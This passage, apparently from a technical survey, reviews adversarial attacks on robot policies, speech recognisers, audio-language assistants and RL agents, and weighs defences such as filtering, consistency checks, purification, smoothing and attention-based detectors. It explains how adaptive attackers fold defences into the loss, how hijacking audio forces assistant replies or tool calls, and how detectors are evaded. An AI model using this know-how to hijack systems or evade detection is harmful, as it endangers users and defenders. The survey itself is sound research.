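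When computed from 30 frames, the patch made OpenVLA fail 81.0% of simulated tasks on average. Three earlier patch attacks averaged between 55% and 59% with the same 30 frames. With only ten frames, the new attack's average fell to 58.7%. Computing a patch took about 50 seconds on a high-end graphics card, and the attacker would still have to print it, so they would probably have to use it on a later run of the same task.

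This study has the most thorough test on a real robot. The researchers mounted an 18-centimetre printed patch in the workspace, facing the camera, and ran each of two tasks 50 times with the patch and 50 times without it. The patch cut the arm's success rate from 72% to 12% at putting a bottle in a pot, and from 58% to 8% at moving a toy tiger between bowls. The evidence from real robots is therefore much stronger for patches that make a task fail than for patches that force a chosen action.

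## What defences achieve

The best test of a defence is an adaptive attacker, who knows how the defence works and optimises against it. Defensive distillation, for example, stopped nearly all earlier attacks on image classifiers, but Carlini and Wagner's attacks defeated it.

Suppose a defence, D, changes each recording before the recogniser receives it. An adaptive attacker puts D inside the loss:

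minimise over δ: loss(D(x + δ), t), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

If a defence changes the input in a way that has a useful gradient, the attacker can use that gradient directly. If the defence rounds values, the attacker can calculate the gradient as if the rounding changed nothing, as Carlini and Wagner did for MP3 compression. If it makes random choices, the attacker averages over them, a method called expectation over transformation. If the defence is a detector, which flags suspicious inputs instead of changing them, the attacker adds the detector's score to the loss as a penalty.

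A defence that fails against an attacker who doesn't know about it needs no further testing. Success against such an attacker proves much less.

### Filtering, compression and bursts of noise

The simplest defences change the sound slightly to try to destroy a fragile perturbation while keeping the speech clear. A low-pass filter removes high frequencies, and compression discards fine detail, including the masked sounds where some attackers hide their perturbations. Chen and colleagues, who developed AudioHijack, left masking out of their comparison because earlier work had shown that simple filtering easily removes perturbations hidden this way.

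Adaptive attackers can usually get past these defences by making the perturbation louder, as Carlini and Wagner had to do for theirs to survive MP3 compression. In *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency* (2018), Yang, Li and colleagues found that input transformations borrowed from image defences gave recognisers only limited protection and failed against more advanced attacks.

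Wong and Shen tested a low-pass filter on Whisper's smallest English-only model, against a prefix that makes the model write nothing. They divided the prefix's effect on the transcripts with the filter by its effect without the filter. For example, if a prefix raises the share of empty transcripts by 80 percentage points without a filter and by 20 with one, a quarter of the attack's power remains. The filter weakened the attack most when its cut-off was between 6,500 and 7,000 Hz. Mu-law compression, a telephone technique that rounds quiet samples more finely than loud ones, did not weaken the attack.

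The filter result is odd because a lower cut-off removes the same frequencies and more, so it should disrupt the prefix at least as much. Most of the paper's results come from single runs, so the dip may be due to chance. Wong and Shen also fitted the prefix without the filter. An adaptive attacker could include the filter in the search, since it is linear and has an exact gradient, or could avoid high frequencies. A filter with a 6,500 Hz cut-off would leave Yakura and Sakuma's over-the-air perturbations almost unchanged, since they stay below 4,000 Hz.

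Liu and colleagues, who developed GhostPrefix, mostly discuss defences without measuring them. Moderate, steady white noise barely affects their over-the-air prefixes, because they included such noise in the search. They observed that playing clicks, claps or brief tones over the prefix noticeably lowered the success rate, but they give no figure. A transcription service could add such bursts to the start of every recording, though this would somewhat reduce accuracy and speed. An attacker could respond by including random bursts in the search, a case Liu and colleagues leave to future work.

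A universal prefix also has a weakness that ordinary perturbations lack, because the attacker plays the same sound to many victims. Liu and colleagues suggest that a service could look for repeats by comparing the first second of many recordings. But their prefixes imitate phone notifications and car horns, which also recur in unaltered recordings.

### Checking a transcript for consistency

Yang and colleagues proposed the temporal-dependency check, in which the defender transcribes a whole recording, then the first part alone, and checks whether the second transcript matches the beginning of the first.

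Carlini and Wagner altered a recording of "without the dataset the article is useless" so that a speech recogniser transcribed it as "okay google browse to evil dot com". The first half of the unaltered recording, transcribed alone, should give something like "without the dataset", which matches the start of the full transcript. But the attacker chose the perturbation for the whole recording, and the network's output for the first half may depend on sounds in the second. The first half of the altered recording, transcribed alone, might therefore give "without the day set", which doesn't match "okay google browse".

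Yang and colleagues found that this check distinguished altered recordings from normal ones and withstood the adaptive attacks they tried. An attacker can aim for consistency by adding a second loss that pushes the first half of the recording to transcribe as the first half of the target sentence. If the defender cuts the recording at a random point, the attacker can average the loss over many cuts. *Generating Robust Audio Adversarial Examples with Temporal Dependency* (2020) later presented an attack designed to preserve the consistency that the check relies on.

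The check also seems poorly suited to detecting prefix attacks. If a prefix inserts "give me a wrong answer" before the speaker's words, the first half of the recording contains the whole prefix and should produce the same inserted phrase as the full recording. If a prefix silences the recogniser, both transcripts are empty, so they match.

Liu and colleagues suggest instead transcribing each recording with both a CTC decoder and an attention decoder, and rejecting it if the transcripts disagree. This defence should work better against prefixes that silence the model than against prefixes that insert a phrase. Prefixes can insert a phrase into the output of either kind of model, so an attacker might find one that works on both. But in Lu and colleagues' experiments, prefixes almost never made a CTC model output nothing or replaced its whole transcript, so a prefix that silences the attention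 decoder would probably cause a disagreement.

### Purification and voting

A defender can also try to restore the original sound with a diffusion model trained on clean recordings. The defender adds enough random noise to mask the perturbation, then uses the model to remove the noise. The perturbation survives if the defender adds too little noise, but too much also masks parts of the speech, which the model then has to generate without knowing the original.

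*Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model* (2023) tested purification with a diffusion model on systems that recognise single spoken commands. Purification was more robust than earlier defences, even against adaptive white-box attackers. Choosing among a short list of commands is a classification task, so the result doesn't show that purification protects the transcript of a whole sentence.

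Randomised smoothing adds noise too, but it makes many noisy copies of the input and takes a vote. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that a classifier's winning label can't change as long as

‖δ‖₂ < σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label (which must be above one half), and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The guarantee covers every perturbation below that size, so it also holds against adaptive attackers.

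Treating each possible sentence as a label would give a recogniser only a very weak guarantee. Suppose σ is 0.01, on a scale where the loudest possible sample is 1, and 84% of the noisy copies produce exactly the same sentence. Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1, so the guarantee covers perturbations with a Euclidean length below 0.01. Spread evenly over the 80,000 samples of a five-second recording, this allows a change of 0.000035 per sample, or about one step of 16-bit audio. Often there would be no guarantee at all, because transcripts that differ by one word count as different sentences, and the votes may be too divided for any sentence to get half.

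*Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (Olivier and Raj, 2021) therefore uses ROVER, an older method for merging the output of several recognisers, to combine the transcripts. ROVER lines up the transcripts so that corresponding words share a column, then takes a vote in each column.

| Noisy copy | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Word 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
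| 1 | turn | the | light | off |
| 2 | turn | the | lights | off |
| 3 | turn | (no word) | light | off |
| Result of vote | turn | the | light | off |

All three sentences in this example differ, so voting on whole sentences would produce a tie, but voting within each column produces a clear winner.

Olivier and Raj also use speech enhancement to reduce the noise they add. They report that their strongest defence withstood every adaptive attack that used inaudible noise, and that only very high distortion broke it. This evidence is experimental, because the theorem for a vote on one label doesn't cover a vote on aligned words. It also doesn't rule out attacks that use audible sound, such as a prefix disguised as a car horn.

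### Defending audio-language models

Chen and colleagues adapted several existing defences to protect voice assistants from AudioHijack. Most of their tests used recordings the attacker had made without knowing about the defence.

One defence was to put examples of injected and normal recordings in the model's prompt as a warning. This lowered the attack's success rate by less than 7 percentage points for most kinds of misbehaviour, and by more for refusals and malicious links. Another defence was to ask the model to compare its reply with the user's request and report any inconsistency. This caught openly malicious replies more often, but almost never caught a claim that the model couldn't hear the recording, which looks like an honest answer.

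Two of the detectors disturb the recording and measure how much the model's output probabilities change. One masks some of the audio tokens, and the other, WaveGuard, applies distortions such as filtering and resampling. The table gives their results as the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial recording gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

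The last detector looks for AudioHijack's effect on the model's attention weights. For each layer and attention head, it subtracts the attention on the instruction from the attention on the recording. A linear classifier then uses these differences to separate normal patterns from suspicious ones.

| Detector | Did the attacker know about it? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model reviews its own reply | No | Flags 28% of attacks and 4% of normal replies |
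| Masked audio tokens | No | AUC of 0.71 to 0.85 |
| WaveGuard distortions | No | AUC below 0.6 |
| Attention weights | No | Catches 93% of attacks; 98% of its alarms are correct |
| Attention weights | Yes | Catches 69% of attacks; 90% of its alarms are correct |

The adaptive attacker in the last row weakened the part of the loss that draws attention to the recording. This lowered the attack's success rate by at most 10 percentage points and raised the share that escaped detection from 7% to 31%. An attacker could go further by adding the detector's score to the loss, which Chen and colleagues did not try. The detector still has one advantage over the others because it measures something the attack needs. An attacker who stopped drawing attention to the recording altogether would probably lose control of the reply.

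The share of correct alarms would be much lower in ordinary use, where attacks are rare. If half the test recordings were clean, the figures for the unsuspecting attacker imply that the detector flags about 2% of clean recordings. At that rate, if an attacker had altered one recording in 1,000, the detector would raise about 20 false alarms for each attack it caught.

### What a guarantee about reward leaves out

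A defender who trains a policy has more options than one who can only filter its input, because training can make the policy less sensitive to false observations. One method, smoothness regularisation, penalises the policy if its action probabilities change much when an attacker replaces the true state with a nearby false one. The car in the earlier example brakes with probability 0.9 when shown one false state and 0.2 when shown another. If smoothing narrows this range to between 0.5 and 0.6, the attacker's choice of false state can change the braking probability by at most 0.1.

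In adversarial training, a simulated attacker searches for false observations that lower the policy's reward, and the policy learns to earn a high reward despite them. Certified defences compute a lower bound on the reward that holds under any attack within the assumed limits.

Both methods protect only the reward. Suppose a car earns a reward of 10 on either of two routes, but only one passes the crossing where an attacker wants to cause congestion. Without an attack, the car always takes the other route. If the attacker diverts it past the crossing every time, it still earns 10. A certificate that the reward can never fall below 10 therefore remains true, even though the attacker fully controls which route the car takes.

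Adversarial training also fails to prepare the car for an attack that changes its route without changing its reward. The simulated attacker is trained to lower the reward, so the car never practises against this attack. Regret-based training reduces the difference between the rewards with and without an attack, but here that difference is already zero. Smoothness regularisation can help because it limits changes in the actions themselves, regardless of the reward.

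### Time-discounted robust training

Yamabe and colleagues, who developed the Behavior Imitation Attack, designed a defence against attackers who want a particular behaviour. The defender doesn't know what that behaviour is, so Yamabe and colleagues looked for a limit on the attacker's gain that holds for any goal. They describe the goal by a reward, R_tgt, which the attacker receives for each step of the victim's behaviour and which never exceeds R̄. The gain is the attacker's expected total reward with the attack minus the total without it. Their theorem states

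( gain / (√2 · R̄) )² ≤ Σ_t γᵗ/(1 − γ) · average of KL( π(·|s_t) ‖ π∘ν(·|s_t) )

The KL term compares the victim's action probabilities in state s_t with and without the attack. The average is over the states the victim reaches at step t without an attack. The discount factor γ, slightly less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. If the false observations never change the action probabilities, the right-hand side is zero and the attacker gains nothing.

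The published constant appears to be too small. Suppose a car normally never turns into a certain street, where the attacker would earn 1 point per step for the rest of the journey. An attack makes it turn with probability 0.001 at each step. If γ is 0.99 and the journey has no time limit, the formula gives a maximum gain of 4.5, but the actual gain is about 9. Dividing the right-hand side by a further (1 − γ) corrects the bound, raising the maximum to 450. The correction scales every step equally, so it doesn't affect Yamabe and colleagues' conclusion about timing.

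That conclusion comes from the factor γᵗ. With γ at 0.99, a change in the action probabilities at step 100 counts 37% as much as the same change at the start, and one at step 300 counts 5% as much. Early changes count more partly because they affect everything that follows, and partly because the attacker is assumed to value later rewards less. The weights would be misleading for an attacker who cares only about one event near the end.

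Time-discounted robust training puts the same weights into the training objective:

minimise −(victim's reward) + λ · max over ν of Σ_t γᵗ · KL( π(·|s_t) ‖ π∘ν(·|s_t) )

Uniform smoothing uses the same penalty without γᵗ. It restricts the policy equally at every step, which can prevent the precise movements that a task requires. The discounted version restricts the policy less at later steps. But the policy doesn't receive the time as an input, so it must respond to a given state in the same way whether that state occurs early or late.

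Yamabe and colleagues tested the defences on the ten robot-arm tasks from their attack experiments. For each task, they recorded the highest reward that any of six attacks earned for the attacker. The table gives averages over the ten tasks.

| How the victim was trained | Attacker's reward |
| --- | --- |
| No defence | 3,229 |
| Adversarial training, two versions | 2,849 and 2,453 |
| Regret-based training | 2,349 |
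| Smoothing in critical states only | 1,687 |
| Uniform smoothing | 765 |
| Time-discounted smoothing | 1,282 |

In slides about the work, Yamabe and colleagues call adversarial training ineffective against these attacks, but the results varied by task. One version cut the attacker's reward from 4,268 to 532 when the goal was pulling a handle, but raised it from 3,031 to 4,383 when the goal was opening a faucet. A defender who doesn't know the attacker's goal therefore couldn't rely on this defence.

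The paper's main claim is that time-discounted training is about as robust as uniform smoothing and improves performance on the victim's own task by 28.2% on average. The robustness claim holds for nine of the ten tasks. In the tenth, where the attacker wanted the arm to close a drawer, uniform smoothing cut the attacker's reward to 4, while time-discounted training left it at 4,860, slightly more than with no defence.

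That same test also had the largest performance gain, 96.5%, which raises the average to 28.2%. Uniform smoothing had protected the arm there but made it much worse at its normal work. The discounted version recovered the performance but lost the protection. Over the nine tasks where the two defences are similarly robust, the average gain is about 21%. The discounted version still performed better than uniform smoothing on every task.

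Yamabe and colleagues acknowledge that their defence has no certified guarantee. The theorem could provide one only if the defender knew the largest KL term any attack could cause, and the bound is loose. With the corrected constant and γ at 0.99, the bound allows the attacker the maximum possible reward when the KL is only 0.005 at every step. The theorem is therefore more useful as a guide to training than as proof that a trained policy is safe.

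### Why robust policies perform worse

The loss of performance under uniform smoothing is part of a wider pattern. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) studied why it occurs in *On the Tension between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*. In theory, the loss is often avoidable, because if false observations can't change which action is best, a single policy is optimal both with and without an attacker.

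Training four simulated robots against the strongest possible attacker reduced the reward they earned without an attack by 32% to 72%. Li and colleagues attribute this to gradient-based training, which improves a policy in small steps and stops where no small step helps. A strong attacker sharply lowers the value of every fragile policy, including those on the way to a better one, so training gets stuck at a policy that is robust but earns little. In a toy problem with two states and two actions, training got stuck in this way from about a third of the starting points.

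The proposed remedy, BARPO, uses a milder simulated attacker, which picks the false observation that changes the policy's action probabilities the most instead of the one that reduces the reward the most. BARPO also mixes in some ordinary training. The table gives the reward without an attack, followed by the reward under the most damaging of six attacks.

| Robot | Ordinary training | Strongest attacker in training | BARPO |
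| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

These results suggest that much of the lost performance comes from the training method and is avoidable. But even with BARPO, the robots lost between 34% and 64% of their reward under the worst attack. All six attacks are designed to lower the reward or disturb the policy's actions, so the experiment doesn't show how well BARPO would resist an attacker trying to force a particular behaviour.

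### Attacks that ignore the budget

Most of these defences assume that the attacker can change each number in an observation only slightly. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this assumption explains much of the defences' success against attacks on images. A small change to every pixel leaves a pedestrian in the same place in the image, so a good defence can recover the true scene, but their attack, SHIFT, removes the pedestrian from the image altogether.

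The SHIFT attack uses a diffusion model trained to generate the next screen from recent screens and actions. As the model generates a screen, the attacker uses the victim's own network to steer it towards one that leads the victim to choose an action that is bad in the true state. A second network steers the screen back whenever it starts to look unrealistic. The attacker knows the policy and its defences, and sees the true state at every step.

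The attack has two versions. SHIFT-O generates each screen from the true history, so the scene stays mostly accurate but an important object may be missing. SHIFT-I generates each screen from the false history the victim has already seen, so the victim sees a consistent but false course of events. In one example, a car is approaching a pedestrian crossing, but the screens show that it has already driven past.

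Sun and colleagues tested agents with several defences, including two based on diffusion models. One, DMBP, uses recent observations to reconstruct the true screen. The other, DP-DQN, combines a similar reconstruction with a cautious policy. The table gives average scores when the attacker altered every screen.

| Defence | Pong, SHIFT-I | Freeway, SHIFT-O | Freeway, SHIFT-I | Driving simulator, SHIFT-I |
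| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defence, no attack | 21.0 | 34.1 | 34.1 | 40.3 |
| No defence | −21.0 | 1.2 | 12.2 | 6.2 |
| Smoothing (SA-DQN) | −20.8 | 19.4 | 19.4 | 3.7 |
| DP-DQN | −21.0 | 21.8 | 10.6 | 4.8 |
| DMBP | −20.6 | 22.0 | 19.2 | 6.2 |

In Pong, −21 is the worst possible score. In Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, DP-DQN scored 29.0 under projected gradient descent with a budget of 15/255, so it did resist ordinary perturbations. But it scored only 10.6 against SHIFT-I, slightly less than an undefended agent. In the driving simulator, none of the three defences did better than no defence.

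Sun and colleagues say that SHIFT breaks all known defences and lowers rewards by more than half. The second claim is too broad, because in Freeway the agents with smoothing and DMBP kept more than half of the normal score under both versions of SHIFT. The defences also helped considerably against SHIFT-O in that game, where it reduced the undefended agent's score to 1.2.

SHIFT's screens fall outside the set that a certificate for small perturbations covers, so SHIFT doesn't disprove any such certificate. SHIFT also falls outside Li and colleagues' theoretical setting, because removing a pedestrian from a picture changes which action looks best. A defender could widen the set of false observations, but no policy can respond correctly to a pedestrian if it receives exactly the same picture whether or not one is there.

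The experiments measured only lost reward. An attacker could presumably steer the diffusion model towards pictures that produce a chosen action, but Sun and colleagues did not test this. They found that no attack in their comparison produced pictures that met all three conditions of changing the meaning of the scene, fitting the victim's history and staying close to the true picture. SHIFT-O can make an object vanish from one screen to the next. SHIFT-I avoids such jumps, but its pictures drift away from the true ones, so the victim could detect the attack by obtaining a single true picture before the harm occurs.

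## Whether the problem goes beyond classifiers

Most attacks on speech recognisers, assistants and agents reuse methods developed for image classifiers. A sceptic could conclude that these systems have no weakness of their own, because they inherit a known one from the classifiers they contain, and that adapting the attacks to them is just engineering.

### The case for a single weakness

DeepSpeech works as a 28-way classifier that runs once per frame, and the second stage of Carlini and Wagner's attack applies their loss for image labels to each frame. Similarly, an autoregressive decoder picks each token from a fixed vocabulary, and an Atari agent picks one of up to 18 actions for each screen. The enchanting attack influences the agent only through an ordinary targeted attack on a classifier, repeated at every step. Lin and colleagues asked whether an agent that uses a neural network for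 pattern recognition also inherits the network's vulnerability.

*Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) treats a whole language model as one classifier. Each possible continuation of t tokens counts as a class, so a vocabulary of V tokens gives Vᵗ classes, or 2.5 billion when V = 50,000 and t = 2. Under this definition, any system with a finite number of possible outputs is a classifier. The definition is therefore too broad to help predict how an attacker would proceed or which outputs they could force.

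Chen and colleagues, who developed AudioHijack, group speech recognisers with audio classifiers as discriminative models, which an attacker fools by pushing an input across a decision boundary. They treat steering an assistant's open-ended reply as a separate problem, partly because the attacker controls only some of the input and can't see the user's instruction.

That limit on access is a real difficulty, but it comes from the attacker's circumstances rather than from how the model works. The contrast between discriminative and generative models is less convincing, because Whisper also generates its text one token at a time, and AudioHijack and the attacks on Whisper minimise the same kind of loss on a fixed target text.

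### What the attacker needs besides a classifier attack

An attack on a classifier starts with a target label for the input, whereas an attack on a speech recogniser starts with a target sentence and no labels for the individual audio frames. Carlini and Wagner could use their frame-by-frame loss only after the CTC loss had found an alignment between the sentence and the frames. Any wrong label defeats an image classifier, but they point out that making a recogniser write "test sentense" instead of "test sentence" does little for an attacker.

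In an autoregressive model, each output also depends on the earlier ones. Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Cramming*, looked for a single input vector that makes a language model reproduce a given passage. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, predicted 99.1% of the tokens correctly when it was given the correct earlier tokens at every step, but 0.4% when it had to continue from its own output. The few errors fell mostly on the first two tokens, so the model built the rest of the text on a wrong beginning. In another comparison, accuracy fell from 99.96% to 40% without the correct earlier tokens. An attack can therefore succeed at almost every classification and still fail to force the passage.

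This dependence can also help an attacker, as it did when a short prefix silenced an attention decoder but not a CTC recogniser. The results differed because the two decoders combine their outputs differently, a detail that is lost when both systems are described as classifiers.

To force a chosen state on an agent, the attacker also has to plan a sequence of actions, taking into account how the environment responds to each one. A classifier attack can make the agent choose "up", but it doesn't show the attacker whether "up" leads towards the target state.

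Attackers have made robot arms perform chosen tasks and an image decoder draw chosen pictures. The robots are the hardest case for a sceptic who thinks the weakness comes from classification, because their actions are continuous numbers, with no classes or decision boundaries. The sceptic could plausibly reply that neural networks in general have the weakness, but would then have to give up the claim that classification is its source.

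The table compares the main cases. "Extra machinery" is what the attacker needs beyond a loss and its gradient.

| Victim | Output controlled | Loss | Extra machinery | What limits success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Image classifier | One label | Gap between the target's score and the best other score | None | Size of the perturbation |
| CTC recogniser | A sentence | CTC loss | Sum over alignments | Characters per second; distortion in a room |
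| Autoregressive recogniser | A sentence or an empty transcript | Sum of −log p over the target's tokens | For a universal prefix, averaging over recordings | For a universal prefix, length of the target |
| Audio-language model | Part of a reply, or a tool call | Sum of −log p over the target's tokens | Averaging over user instructions; attention penalty; gradient estimate for a tokeniser | Small codebooks; long recordings |
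| Translation model | Keywords | Score gap at the keyword's best position | Projection to real words | Number of keywords; preserving the meaning |
| Atari agent | A state some steps later | Classifier loss for the planned action | Video model and planner | Prediction errors; length of the plan |
| Robot with continuous actions | A whole behaviour | Reward from a discriminator | Demonstrations; reinforcement learning against the victim | What the victim does in nearby false states |

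The last column is the best evidence against the sceptic's view that agents merely inherit a classifier's weakness. Even perfect control of the agent's actions would not help an attacker whose video model can't predict where the enemies will go. If the sceptic were right, a perturbation that reliably forced single actions would be enough.

### How much output an attacker can control

Fort tried to measure how much text an attacker can force from a given amount of input. Fort added a perturbation to the embeddings of the first a input tokens, each a vector of d numbers, and used gradient descent to make the model continue with t randomly chosen tokens. This avoids any rounding to real words. The longest target that the attack could force grew in proportion to the input it controlled:

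t_max = κ · f · a / n

Here t_max is the target length at which the success rate falls to 50%, f is the fraction of each vector that the attacker can change, and n is the number of texts on which the same perturbation must work at once, each with its own target. The attack multiplier, κ, is the number of tokens that the attacker can force by changing one full vector, and it depends on the model.

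For Pythia-1.4B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, κ was about 128. One vector could therefore force about 128 tokens, a quarter of a vector about 32, and eight vectors about 1,000.

Fort explains the proportion by counting bits. Each vector in Pythia-1.4B has 2,048 numbers of 16 bits, or 32,768 bits. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,304 takes log₂ 50,304, or about 15.6 bits, so 128.4 tokens take about 2,005 bits. The attacker therefore needs about 16 bits of input for each bit of output. Fort calls this ratio the attack resistance, χ:

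χ = d · p / (κ · log₂ V)

where p is the number of bits in each number. If χ were the same for every model, κ would depend only on the size of the vectors and the vocabulary.

| Model | Numbers per vector (d) | Tokens forced per vector (κ) | Input bits per output bit (χ) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 24 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70 | 15.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128 | 16.3 |
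| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 105 | 25.0 |
| Phi-1 | 2,048 | 43 | 49.0 |
| Phi-1.5 | 2,048 | 78 | 26.8 |

Fort calls χ remarkably constant, at about 16 to 25. That is roughly true within the Pythia family, but Microsoft's Phi-1 needs twice as many bits as the top of that range. κ also varies threefold among three models with vectors of the same size.

The meaning of the 50% threshold is also unclear. Fort's text defines success as forcing every target token, but the graph captions refer to the fraction of target tokens predicted correctly. If the threshold refers to that fraction, half the tokens at t_max were wrong, and κ greatly overstates how much text the attacker could force exactly.

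Fort then replaced input tokens in Pythia-70M, trying every token in the vocabulary at each position. Forcing one output token took about eight replacements, whereas changing one vector could force 24 tokens. Measured in bits, however, replacing tokens was more efficient, with a χ of about 8 compared with 22. Text models therefore seem harder to attack through words mainly because each word gives the attacker so few bits.

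A similar count for speech helps explain why Carlini and Wagner needed so little extra distortion to add characters. At DeepSpeech's maximum of 50 characters a second, the text carries about 240 bits a second. At that rate they needed an average perturbation of −18 dB, which has about 13 bits per sample if the recording uses the full 16-bit range. That is about 208,000 bits a second, or almost 900 for each bit of text. Fort's χ may not apply to a speech recogniser, but the attacker had far more input bits per bit of output than attacks on the language models required.

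Counting bits is less useful for attacks on agents. Choosing among 18 actions takes only about 4 bits, which an attacker can easily supply, but the count doesn't measure how hard it is to plan a route to the target state.

### Later measurements

Two later studies measured a similar capacity, this time to find out how much text a vector can store. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, placed trainable vectors before a text and adjusted them until the model predicted at least 99% of its tokens, given the correct earlier ones. Capacity again grew almost linearly with the number of vectors. With 16 vectors, Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 7,168 tokens. Mamba, a language model that isn't a transformer, could also reproduce hundreds of tokens from one vector.

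The number of tokens depended on the text. With a single vector, Llama-3.1-8B reproduced 1,568 tokens from books but 792 tokens of random words. The vector contributed about the same amount of information in both cases (roughly 4,900 and 4,500 bits), but this was enough for more tokens from books because the model could already predict much of their text. An attacker should therefore be able to force a longer passage if it is natural text, although Fort's initial trials had suggested little difference.

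Kuratov and colleagues also found that vectors of equal size can have different capacities. Llama-3.2-1B and Pythia-1.4B both use vectors of 2,048 numbers, but on random words a vector contributed about 2,300 bits in Llama and 1,100 in Pythia. Fort's figure for Pythia-1.4B was about 2,000 bits, with a less strict threshold.

Tarasov and colleagues required the model to reproduce the text perfectly from its own output. They lengthened the target one token at a time, starting each search from the previous solution. On average, one vector could force 1,438 tokens from Llama-3.1-8B and 430 from Pythia-1.4B. Kuratov and colleagues had reached only 160 tokens of book text on the same Pythia model, so the lower figure partly reflected how hard they searched. When Tarasov and colleagues cut models down to their first few layers and briefly retrained them, the models that kept more layers had higher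 capacity, so capacity depends on more than the size of the vector.

These studies support Fort's linear relationship within a model, but not a single value of χ for all models. In all of them, the researchers set the vectors directly and did not limit the size of the perturbation. Fort argues that image and audio inputs expose language models to such attacks because these inputs enter as vectors. But an attacker who supplies a sound or picture must still work through an encoder, which may not be able to produce the vectors they want.

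### What the theories imply for models without labels

The linear explanation of adversarial examples doesn't depend on labels, because tiny changes to the input can add up in the same way whether the output is a score for "gibbon" or the force of a robot's motor. The theory therefore predicts that policies with continuous actions are vulnerable, especially if they take many numbers as input. But it covers only the response to a single input, and the DeepSpeech experiments are evidence against it for speech.

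Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attribute the weakness to patterns in the data that help a classifier predict the label but are easy to disturb. For two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if

average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ

for some positive ρ, and robustly useful if it stays so under the worst allowed perturbation:

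average of [ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

Suppose f is 0.1 for every dog (y = +1) and −0.1 for every cat (y = −1). The first average is 0.1, so the feature identifies the animal perfectly. If an attacker can shift f by 0.3 in either direction, the second average is −0.2, and the feature indicates the wrong animal. Training only for accuracy does not discourage a classifier from using such a feature.

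Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on images built to contain only fragile features, and the networks still classified ordinary images well. This could also explain why an attack made for one model can work on another, since different models can learn the same fragile features.

However, both definitions contain the label y. A word or token could replace it for a speech recogniser, and the best action could replace it for an agent, although which action is best depends on what happens afterwards. There is no obvious replacement for y in a model trained without labels.

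Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested whether the fragile features help models that learn without labels. They extracted the features from a classifier and trained networks on the resulting images in several ways, including diffusion and contrastive learning, which teaches a network to give similar vectors to altered copies of the same image. They then added a simple classifier to each network and compared its accuracy with that reached after training on ordinary images. On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, the fragile features preserved about 65% of the ordinary-image accuracy when networks were trained with labels, but less than 15% with contrastive or diffusion training. Robust features preserved between 78% and 88% with all three methods.

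Li and colleagues conclude that the fragile features are shortcuts specific to one way of training. Adversarial examples also rarely transferred between networks trained in different ways. Similarly, in speech, perturbations transferred between self-supervised recognisers but hardly affected Whisper. Models trained without labels could have their own fragile features, but features taken from a labelled classifier don't explain why those models are vulnerable.

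*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) compares the images that a network confidently assigns to a concept with the natural images that people assign to it. The dimensionality of the network's set is orders of magnitude higher. The paper tests image models, including CLIP, which learns from captions instead of a fixed list of labels. It doesn't test speech recognisers or agents, though the same comparison could be made for the sounds that a recogniser transcribes as "okay google".

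These theories explain why a small change to an input can alter a model's response. None of them covers the planning that an attack on an agent needs, and they fit the attacks on Go programs poorly because the adversary makes only legal moves.
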